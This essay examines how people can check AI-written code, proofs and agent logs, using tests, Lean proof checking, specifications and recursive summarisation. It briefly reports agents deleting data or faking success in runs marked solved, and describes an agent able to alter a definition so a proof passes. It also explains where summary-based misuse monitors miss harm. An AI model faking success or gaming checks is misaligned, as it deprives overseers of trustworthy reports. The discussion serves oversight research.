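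Splitting the work into smaller steps did not make it practical to read all the code. The average pull request would have contained about 6,250 lines of the final code. At five seconds a line, each would take nearly nine hours to read, and all of them would take about 139 working days. The project lasted about 72 working days, and Toub estimated that it took roughly three weeks of his own time. Teammates reviewed the work, but a section of Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) is titled "No Human Read All 800,000 Lines of Rust".

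### What passing tests can miss

Bun's stray byte is typical of what goes wrong in a port. Engineer's Codex argues that rewrites suit agents because the existing program acts as a specification, but that agents miss its hidden behaviour. Some of that undocumented behaviour matters to users. When Downie moved his blogging software to a newer framework, old web addresses and existing passwords still had to work, and someone testing a brand-new blog would have no reason to check either.

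Programmers call the general problem Hyrum's Law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. It holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its documentation promises. Information hiding therefore works less well in practice than in Parnas's example. Even when an interface hides how a module stores text, users can still rely on how the module happens to treat a stray byte.

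New software has a further problem, because the agent that writes the code often writes the tests too. Suppose the shop's agent takes "price" to mean list price. It writes a system that refunds £60 for the discounted pan, then a test that expects £60. The test passes because it contains the same misunderstanding as the code, which can happen without any attempt to game the test.

Having a second agent write the tests helps only if it makes different mistakes from the agent that wrote the code. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote a program to the same specification. When every version was run on the same million inputs, at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of them, far more than independent mistakes would produce. Two copies of one AI model probably have more in common than two programmers do. The copies of Claude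 that reviewed the Bun port caught many errors, but they would have been least likely to catch a misunderstanding they shared with the copy that wrote the code.

Tests also miss poor structure. Suppose the agent gets discounts right but copies the formula into three files. Every test passes. A year later the shop changes its discount rules, someone updates only two of the files, and some refunds are wrong again. Parnas would have hidden the formula in one module, but both designs pass a test of today's refunds.

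Maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, look at structure, so their decisions give some idea of how much tests miss. Researchers asked four active maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 patches written by AI models, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each patch. The patches addressed 95 real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades patches automatically by running tests, and 265 of the patches had passed.

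Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict, so they also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. The researchers divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches approved scored 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. The maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's coding standards. They rejected others because the patch broke different code or didn't properly solve the problem, so the tests had missed ordinary errors too.

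The result doesn't establish a current failure rate. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments. The maintainers also lacked some of their usual automated checks. Better models and a round of feedback would probably narrow the gap, but a test that doesn't measure structure wouldn't show whether they had.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request often exist to check one specific change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seems to have been rare in the maintainers' experiment. They looked at failed patches for 27 of the problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one.

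### Where to leave code unread

Schluntz's main advice on structure was to use unread AI code in what he called "leaf nodes", parts of a program that nothing else depends on. Problems in a leaf node mostly stay there, whereas if forty other parts call a badly designed function, its errors can spread to all of them, and changing it later means checking each one. He wanted engineers to keep a deep understanding of the core, which other people would build on, and expected models to gradually become reliable enough for more of it.

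The advice limits technical debt well, but it is a less reliable guide to harm. The shop's refund system could be a leaf, since no other part of the program needs it, but it pays out money. A leaf that can write to the customer database could also damage data that everything else uses. Before leaving a leaf unread, a reviewer should therefore check what it has permission to do as well as what depends on it. The shop owner would need help even to identify the leaves, because the dependencies are in code she can't read.

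Both big rewrites went against this advice. Other companies build products on Bun, and Jovanović lists the Copilot command-line tool, VS Code and Visual Studio among the products that use GitHub's runtime. The engineers doing the rewrites could take this risk because they had extensive tests that didn't depend on the new code and knew the old programs well enough to investigate when something looked wrong. A team writing a new core component starts with neither advantage.

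### Should people still read the code?

By 2026 programmers openly disagreed about how much AI-written code to read. Those who favor reading less, including Willison, can point to errors like the vanishing line in Bun, which a careful reader could easily have missed.

They can also argue that bad structure has become cheaper to fix. Sumner put the cost of the Bun port at about $165,000 in AI usage and thought it would otherwise have taken three engineers a year. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, likewise says that a rewrite the size of GitHub's wasn't affordable before agents. A team that can have its code reorganised in a few weeks has less reason to read every change just to keep the structure tidy. Some developers already ship code they would struggle to review. Danjou, for example, can't write Rust but released a command-line tool written in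 it.

Other teams still review code closely. In May 2025, Microsoft began trying out a coding agent on the main code of .NET, its widely used programming platform. The team merged 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests and kept full ownership of the code. Someone has to repair a program when it fails, and that is much harder if nobody understands it.

Easy rewrites don't remove this difficulty, because a rewrite relies on the same tests and can copy old mistakes. Claude's port copied a bug from Bun's Zig code that made the program reach one place past the end of a list. When the temporary number lowered the file-name limit, real projects began to trigger that bug too.

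Much of the disagreement depends on whether the team has a good check that doesn't come from the agent. The Bun and GitHub rewrites are strong evidence that people don't need to read every line of a port when they have thorough existing tests and engineers who can investigate failures. They are much weaker evidence about new software because, as Engineer's Codex notes, it is often unclear in advance how a new system should work or whether a particular feature should exist.

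The shop owner's refund system falls somewhere in between. She can't judge its structure, so she needs a programmer or has to accept the risk. But she knows what her customers should get back. Before the agent starts, she could write down a dozen past orders, including some with discounts and partial returns, and the correct refund for each. The agent's code would then fail a test that the agent didn't write, because of its misunderstanding of "price".

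## Specifications and machine-checked proofs

The owner's dozen past orders would test her refund system only on those cases, but a specification can cover every order the shop will ever receive. She could write a rule, such as "never refund more than the customer paid", and have an AI prove that the code follows it. A program called a **proof checker** would confirm the proof, so she would need to read only the rule.

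Until recently, machine-checked proofs took too much labor for most work. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had written a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long and would take about nine working years to read at five seconds a line, but the statement of the theorem fits on two lines.

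### How a proof checker divides the work

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the proof checker most mathematicians use. People write definitions, theorems and proofs in it much as they write programs. This is a tiny model of the refund system, with prices in pounds:

```
def paid   (list discount : Nat) : Nat := list - discount
def refund (list discount : Nat) : Nat := list - discount

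theorem refund_ok (list discount : Nat) :
    refund list discount ≤ paid list discount := by
  unfold refund paid
  omega
```

The first two lines define the amount paid and the amount refunded, both as the list price minus the discount. "Nat" means a whole number, zero or more. The theorem is that the refund is at most the amount paid, for every list price and every discount. The last two lines prove this by replacing the two names with their definitions and then calling "omega", a tool that searches for proofs in simple arithmetic.

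Lean's **kernel**, a small program, checks every logical step of a proof, so a bug in Omega or a guess by the AI that wrote the proof would matter little. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes this split between a small part that people must trust and a search that they needn't. A kernel with no faults never approves an invalid proof, so its verdict is a sound view for errors in the proof.

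A person still has to read the theorem, the definitions it uses, and the list of **axioms**, the statements that the proof assumes. Lean prints this list on request. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, it should contain only three standard axioms. An unfinished proof adds an extra axiom to the list, even if the gap is in another result that the theorem relies on. Custom axioms need particular care because anything follows from a false one. In a 2025 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Jason Rute reckoned that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

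Now suppose someone changes one definition:

```
def paid (list discount : Nat) : Nat := list
```

The theorem reads as before and the same proof still passes, but the theorem now means only that the shop never refunds more than the list price. The faulty system, which refunds £60 for a pan that cost the customer £48, satisfies it. Under the original definition, no one could have proved the theorem for that system, because the £60 refund exceeds the £48 the customer paid after a £12 discount.

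Even the original theorem has a gap, since a shop that never refunds anything would satisfy it. To rule that out, the owner would have to require the refund to equal the amount paid.

The Lean manual recommends a stricter procedure for AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. A trusted person writes the theorem and its definitions in a separate file. A tool called Comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves that exact theorem, with the same definitions and no unexpected axioms. This would catch an agent that changed the definition of "paid" in its own copy. But if the definition in the trusted file is wrong, Comparator can still accept a proof that uses it.

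### Faults in the checker

The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI help, and it exploited a fault in the kernel. Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two programs had unrelated faults. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, but Kumar's proof had passed a week-old version. The Lean team had a fix for the kernel ready an hour after receiving a report of the fault.

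Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, questioned whether second checkers are worth having. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI to find several more faults in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a second checker, caught all of them. This shows that a second checker can fail in different places from the first. But because the faults came from a deliberate search, they don't show that second checkers have caught a false theorem in ordinary use.

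Lean now comes with four extra checkers. One of them, con-leche, has its own computer-checked proof that it can't accept a contradiction, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. de Moura (2026) says in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote the checker and the proof under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which is slightly circular, and con-leche still relies on Lean's compiler. Mathematicians used con-leche in November, when they rushed to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner (2026), who created con-leche, reports in *Riemann con leche* not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked to.

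### Where verified software went wrong

Long before AI could write proofs, a few teams proved real software correct by hand. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the part that controls the rest of the system, unrelated to Lean's kernel). In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia completed a proof that its 8,700 lines of C do only what its specification allows. This rules out crashes, reads past the end of a table and many other errors. Use and testing had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the proof, and the proof exposed another 144.

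The team listed what its proof assumed to be correct: the compiler, the hardware, about 600 lines of assembly code, and the code that starts the system. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler.

Judging seL4 by its specification still takes a lot of reading. The most abstract version was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code, and readers need to know the logic it is written in. Reading the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem instead of its proof saves an enormous amount of work because the statement is short and the proof is long. An operating system has many features, and a full specification has to describe all of them.

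In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues at the University of Washington reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems (programs that keep data consistent across several computers). They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users.

Eleven of the bugs were in the unproved code that connects each system to its network and disks. In Verdi, for example, a system could lose its data if it crashed while saving a copy. Three more bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the proofs. Fonseca's team found no errors in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, so anyone looking for the remaining errors should have started with the proofs' assumptions.

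Lean programs have the same weakness. In April 2026 commenters on Hacker News (2026) discussed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs need to run. The kernel plays no part in running them, so the error did not undermine Lean's theorems, but it could still affect a program that someone had proved correct. Likewise, a proof that the shop's code calculates refunds correctly would not show that the payment provider receives the right number.

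### Which of OpenAI's results did Lean check?

Mathematics lacks most of these connections to the outside world, so it is a cleaner test of proof checking. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and few people could referee a paper in that time.

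A day later the company withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more and, in some cases, corrected the statements themselves.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn papers did. We would expect this if Lean catches sign errors. However, three papers are too few to prove much, and OpenAI may have formalised the easier results first.

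The same post, on a blog that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard started, explains how to interpret Lean code that comes with a paper. The reader must find out which theorem the code proves, then compile the code to check that Lean accepts it. To compile the Fermat proof, Buzzard needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The first step matters more to a reviewer. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw a paper beside working Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result.

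OpenAI's December papers on four-dimensional spheres have a similar gap between what they claim and what Lean checked. They claim that a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The Lean proof covers a single space, while the papers claim that infinitely many exist, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

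Even when the code states the right theorem, it may not check the written argument. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI translating a written proof into Lean succeeds when the code compiles, so it can change steps until they work. The result is still true if the Lean theorem is the intended one. Their objection matters to someone who wants to learn from the written argument or build on its method, but much less to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem holds.

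### Proofs of the wrong statement

Checking the statement can be difficult even for specialists. Buzzard's post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version looks right at first glance, but it is false because whole numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Longer statements are harder to check. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions its statement depends on take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the rarest groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. That makes sense, because a wrong definition would probably leave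 a real group off the list, and the theorem would then be false and unprovable.

This only helps with statements that are too strong. If a mistake makes a theorem weaker than intended, the proof gets easier, and a successful proof does not reveal the mistake.

The problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős include examples of both. Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes running them through Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs. The formal version of problem 480 required m to be non-zero where its writer had meant n, and Aristotle exposed the mistake by finding a counterexample. In problem 56, the conjecture itself lacked a condition. Mathematicians had published a counterexample in 1994 that used a parameter of 212, but Aristotle found a trivial one with numbers as small as 2.

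The flaw in Problem 124 was harder to spot. In November 2025 Aristotle solved the easier of its two versions on its own in a few hours, and at first it looked as if an AI had settled a question open for almost 30 years. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects the problems, confirmed the proof in the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), but pointed out that Erdős had asked two versions. Erdős and three co-authors published the harder one in 1996, and Aristotle's proof doesn't appear to bear on it. The version it solved comes from two collections that Erdős wrote alone the next year. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, says that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

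In this case, the Lean statement accurately translated what Erdős wrote in 1997, but that may not have been what he meant. People noticed this only because they knew the earlier paper.

Hou, Gukov and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how common this is. They ran a Google DeepMind research agent, which wrote its proofs in ordinary language, on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. Experts graded 200 of the candidate solutions and judged 137 to be fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 were meaningfully correct. The other 50 were valid only under a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend.

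A complete Lean proof would close only part of the gap between the 200 candidates and the 13 good ones, although *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on an AI system that writes Lean proofs, suggests that it would close all of it. Joseph Myers argued in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026) that formal proofs can separate the 137 flawed solutions from the other 63 but help much less in deciding whether a solution proves anything interesting. If Lean had removed every flawed solution, about four in five of those left would still have answered the wrong question. The proportion would probably be lower for problems stated more carefully than some of these were.

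### Can non-experts judge a specification?

If experts miss errors in statements, the shop owner has reason to worry about her own specification, which she may not write herself. In the student software projects that *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined, AI agents wrote most of the specifications as well as the code. The specifications looked thorough, and 86% listed acceptance criteria. But the students or their agents edited only 12% of them after work on the code began, and it's unlikely that almost all of them were right the first time.

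AI is now better at writing proofs than at knowing what people want. In 2025 the benchmark VERINA gave AI models 189 small programming tasks in Lean. The best model wrote an accurate specification for about half of them and a successful proof for fewer than one in twenty. The proof figure is badly out of date after Fermat's Last Theorem. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), which reports a roundtable discussion, concludes that the bottleneck has moved from proving programs correct to getting the right specification. The participants expect judging specifications to become a defining human skill.

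Experiments so far suggest that people aren't very good at checking formal specifications. In 2023 Ho Chit Siu, Kevin Leahy and Makai Mann gave 62 people formal rules for a robot playing capture-the-flag on a grid, and asked them whether the rules would keep the robot out of danger and let it finish its task. On average they were right 45% of the time. They did better on valid rules than on faulty ones because they tended to approve the rules they were shown, which is more dangerous in a reviewer than a tendency to reject them. Participants who knew formal methods were particularly overconfident.

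A year later Isabelle Hurley and colleagues tried to improve accuracy by having some people practise on the rules, with feedback for one group. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between those who practised and those who didn't.

Programming experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) describes an experiment in which programmers compared a plain-language account of a function with AI-written assertions, lines of code that state what must be true when the function runs. The programmers were poor judges of the assertions and overconfident in their judgments.

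The evaluation of *SpecSyn* (2026), an AI tool that writes specifications, looks more encouraging. Students who had taken a relevant course rated 70 pairs of programs and specifications without knowing where each specification came from. Their ratings for SpecSyn's specifications did not differ significantly from those for the reference versions. The tool may be good, or the students may have been unable to tell a good specification from a plausible one. The study included no planted errors to test their judgment.

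### Examples, counterexamples and plain language

The owner can look at examples of what a specification computes instead of reading its Lean code. Someone can use Lean to calculate "paid" for a £60 pan with £12 off. The correct definition gives 48 and the altered one gives 60. The owner can see that 60 is wrong even if she can't understand the line that defines "paid".

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) used examples in this way. In its usability study, seven master's students completed specifications for small programs, each with tests that would pass only if the specification was right. With an AI tool, they succeeded in 18 of 21 attempts (85.7%). The students had six weeks of training, and researchers who knew the right answers had written the tests. The result therefore shows that good examples can guide someone to a correct specification,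 but not that a beginner could come up with the examples.

A tool can help to choose them. Sarah Fakhoury and colleagues built TiCoder, which drafts several programs from a request, looks for inputs that give different results, and asks the user which result is right. For the shop, it might ask how much to refund for a discounted pan, because one draft refunds £60 and another £48. The owner wouldn't need to think of discounts herself. In a 2024 study with 15 programmers, those who used TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly. The method relies on differences between the drafts, so it won't help if they all contain the same mistake about what "price" means.

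Counterexamples can expose a bad rule before anyone relies on it. Trying to disprove a statement can show that it is too strong, as Aristotle did with problem 480. If a rule is too weak, a tool may find a bad program that obeys it. Given the rule "never refund more than the customer paid", the tool might produce a shop program that never refunds anything, which would show the owner that she forgot to require refunds.

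Translating a theorem back into plain language can hide a changed definition. An AI could translate the altered theorem as "the refund never exceeds the amount paid", because the name "paid" survived the change. A useful translation would spell out the definition: "the refund never exceeds the list price". People make the same mistake when they describe their own proofs. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a small website's check of 26 Lean files that it had advertised as machine-checked. Six checkers accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

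The owner can also choose rules that are easier to get right. A rule about each single refund would still let a customer return the same pan twice. She could instead require that the refunds on an order never total more than the customer paid for it. Nobody could then prove the faulty system correct, because it refunds £100 on an £80 order when both pans come back. The same is true of a system that refunds the £60 pan twice, at £48 each time. She could write this rule without having thought of either mistake, provided that "paid" means the money that reached her account.

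## Summaries and summaries of summaries

The shop owner can write rules only for things she knows to require. To learn what else her agent did in the 900 actions it took overnight, she could ask someone to summarise the log, such as a colleague or a second AI model. Agents also report on their own work, which raises the question of whether those reports are honest, in addition to the questions below.

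The shortest summary is a single verdict, such as "solved". *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,967 mistakes in 2,518 runs by AI agents in software engineering, computer use and science. Even in runs that counted as solved, some agents had deleted data, corrupted systems or faked their success. A half-page summary has room to mention deleted data, but it will do so only if the summariser finds the deletion in the record and thinks it worth including.

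### Judging a book without reading it

Some records are too long to summarise in one go. **Recursive summarisation** splits the text into parts, summarises each part, then joins the summaries and summarises the result, repeating until one summary is left.

The method comes largely from *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which applied it to whole novels at OpenAI. The model, a version of GPT-3, could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the researchers cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens. The model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary remained. A typical book took four rounds and ended up as fewer than 300 words.

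The team chose books because they wanted to learn how people could judge AI work that takes too long to check. Reading a whole book took a person more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took another hour. Once the team split the task up, a person could read one short input and choose the better of two summaries of it, which took less than a fiftieth of the time. Near the top, the input was a handful of the model's own summaries, so people were helping to train the model to summarise books they hadn't read.

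But the reviewers compared each summary only with its direct input. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A reviewer checking the summary of that summary would see a marriage proposal in both and have no reason to object.

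Wu and colleagues still had to pay people to read the books to find out how good the final summaries were. Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, but on average it did much worse than people. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. Ratings for whole books were also well below those for any individual step, because the final summary contained the errors from every round. A reviewer who approves each step therefore can't assume that the final summary is as good as the steps.

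GPT-3 is long obsolete, and a current model can read an entire novel at once. This means fewer rounds of summarising and would probably have prevented the mistake about the dance, but the summariser still has to decide what to leave out.

### Anthropic's summaries of computer use

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and the company needed to watch for misuse. Classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, are commonly used to check each interaction for harm. But some misuse is visible only across many interactions. A single request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from someone running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks.

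*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, described Anthropic's solution in February 2025. A model first condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language used. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries in a single input, usually all from one user, and writes a usage report. In the report, it breaks down what the user has been doing, analyses possible harms, assigns a harm level and cites representative interactions for a person to read.

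A summary of 200 interactions, each 200,000 tokens long, compresses 40 million tokens. If all of that were text, one person would need about a working year to read it.

Besides saving time, summarising the summaries can reveal patterns that no single interaction shows, such as a click farm across hundreds of interactions. The model also had instructions to flag plainly harmful behaviour that wasn't on its list of known harms, and under those instructions it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

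Anthropic's staff compared a varied sample of the first-level summaries with the original interactions, which included ordinary use and attempts by Anthropic's own testers to misuse the system. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the user had done harm. Both figures include summaries with minor deficiencies.

These are good results, but a high average for completeness can hide a serious weakness. Suppose one interaction in 1,000 is harmful, and the summariser leaves out the harm half the time. Only one summary in 2,000 would be incomplete for that reason, so the overall score would barely change. Including the testers' interactions reduces this problem, since more of them contain something harmful. A separate score for the harmful interactions would be a better test of whether the summariser leaves out harm.

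The usage reports are harder to check because their conclusions are broader. Staff read the report first, and if they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. They found the reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns". But under this procedure, staff didn't go on to read the interactions behind a report that looked harmless, so the check was much better at finding false alarms than missed problems. The team also measured how well the harm levels matched human judgements, but those judgements started from the same reports. The published figures therefore don't give the rate of missed problems.

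Sumers and colleagues say that having people read unflagged conversations raises privacy concerns and is impractical at this scale. The worst behaviour they saw, apart from that of known testers, was a small amount of advertising spam. There may have been little serious misuse, or the summaries may have missed some of it.

A later review by Anthropic leaves the same gap. The company discovered that its filters for biological weapons content had been off for contractors' conversations with its models. It had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 757 of these came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen test conversations,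 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is good evidence about the flagged conversations, but reading some of the unflagged ones would have helped estimate how many Sonnet 5 missed.

### Why rare errors disappear first

Suppose each round of summarising keeps a given fact with probability 0.95, independently of the other rounds. The chance that the fact survives k rounds is then 0.95ᵏ. A typical book needed four rounds, which gives a chance of about 0.81, so nearly one fact in five would be lost.

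Important errors will often be less likely to survive than this, because summarisers keep what seems central or typical, and an error may be neither. Suppose 99% of the facts in a record each survive a round with probability 0.955, and the other 1%, the odd details, survive with probability 0.5. The average is still 0.95. After four rounds, an ordinary fact has an 83% chance of surviving and an odd detail has a 6% chance. Yet 82% of all the facts survive, slightly more than in the first calculation, so someone who measured only the average would think the summaries were fine.

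Common problems also have more chances to reach the top-level summary. If the first round of summaries mentions a problem half the time it occurs, a problem in one passage has a 50% chance of being mentioned, while a problem in ten passages has a 99.9% chance of being mentioned at least once. This helps reviewers find click farms, but not a single line that refunds the wrong amount.

Other errors can be noticed only by combining several facts that look harmless separately. To recognise the discount mistake, the owner needs to know that refund amounts come from the product catalogue, that the catalogue holds list prices, and that the checkout subtracts discounts later. If each fact has an 81% chance of reaching her, independently of the others, she gets all three only 54% of the time. Wu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with novels. Small signs of growing love or resentment may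 each be too minor to include in a chapter summary, though together they are one of the book's main themes.

The calculations assume that rounds of summarising are independent, which is too pessimistic for an error that the first summariser recognises. If the first summary states prominently that customers with discount codes get too much money back, later rounds will probably keep it. But an error that the first summariser mistakes for an ordinary detail is unlikely to survive later rounds.

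### Facts that change on the way

A summary can also misstate a fact it keeps, as the marriage proposal shows. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) warn that repeated merging can amplify hallucinations, or details a model makes up. A detail invented in one summary becomes part of the source text for the next.

More subtly, a summary can drop the conditions attached to a claim. If "refunds are correct for full-price orders" becomes "refunds are correct", the owner can no longer tell that the claim covered only full-price orders.

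Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured this in 4,900 summaries that ten AI models wrote of scientific papers and abstracts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it left out who or how many it applied to, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, one study found that weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.

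Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When models summarized those abstracts, broad conclusions appeared in 89 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 46 of DeepSeek's. The Claude models stayed closer to the originals, with 19 to 40 each. When the researchers told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, DeepSeek's number rose to 87 and ChatGPT-4o's to 80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. A general instruction to be accurate therefore does not reliably reduce broad conclusions.

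The researchers also compared several models with experts who summarise medical papers for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the papers on this measure, so a summary can be short without making this kind of error.

Some broad conclusions are acceptable. The test counts a change from "was frequent" to "is common", which would rarely mislead anyone, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified the broader statements. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. The large differences between models suggest that a reviewer should test the summariser she uses.

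### Describing parts and describing the whole

There is some evidence that AI agents describe small changes better than large ones. On GitHub, programmers divide a proposed change, called a pull request, into smaller steps called commits. Each commit has a short message, and the whole pull request has a description. Agents write both about their own changes, but comparing the messages with the descriptions still gives some idea of how well agents combine small pieces into a larger account.

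In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) scored samples of descriptions of code changes by agents and people on how closely their meaning matched the changes. Agents had a higher median score than people for single commits (0.72 against 0.68) but a slightly lower one for whole pull requests (0.86 against 0.88). Pham and Ghaleb conclude that agents describe individual steps precisely but struggle to combine them.

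That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. The difference for whole pull requests is small, and the median pull request by an agent had only one commit, so there were no separate commits to combine. The researchers also compared each description with the commit messages rather than with the code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared descriptions with the code in 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people, and the agents' descriptions scored slightly higher on every measure.

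Neither result would reassure the shop owner much. Similarity scores measure whether a text is about the right things, so two descriptions can score as very similar even if only one mentions discounts, which is the fact she needs.

### The caveat at the bottom of the slide

People lose decisive facts in the same way. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater and presented their analysis to NASA staff on slides. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

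The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reproduced one of the slides, with comments by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information. The slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". Tufte pointed out that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, but a busy manager could easily take the title to mean that the real damage would be less than the model predicted. The last line, at the bottom of six levels of headings and bullet points, gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The engineers were applying their model to an object 640 times larger than anything in its data. Later analysis reduced this to 400 times, still far outside the model's range. Tufte suggested that a better title would have said the two models were irrelevant.

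Anyone who read to the end could find the caveat, but its position made it look like a technical detail. The Mission Management Team, one level up, made the decisions during the flight and had even less chance of noticing it. The team spent three minutes on the subject, while the engineers' briefing took 40. The Board wrote that information gets "rolled-up" as it rises through an organisation.

The same thing had happened before launch. Foam had hit a shuttle booster on an earlier flight. The review before the next launch mostly repeated old assessments of foam loss, and the review before Columbia's flight didn't discuss the strike at all, as each successful flight made the problem seem less worth mentioning.

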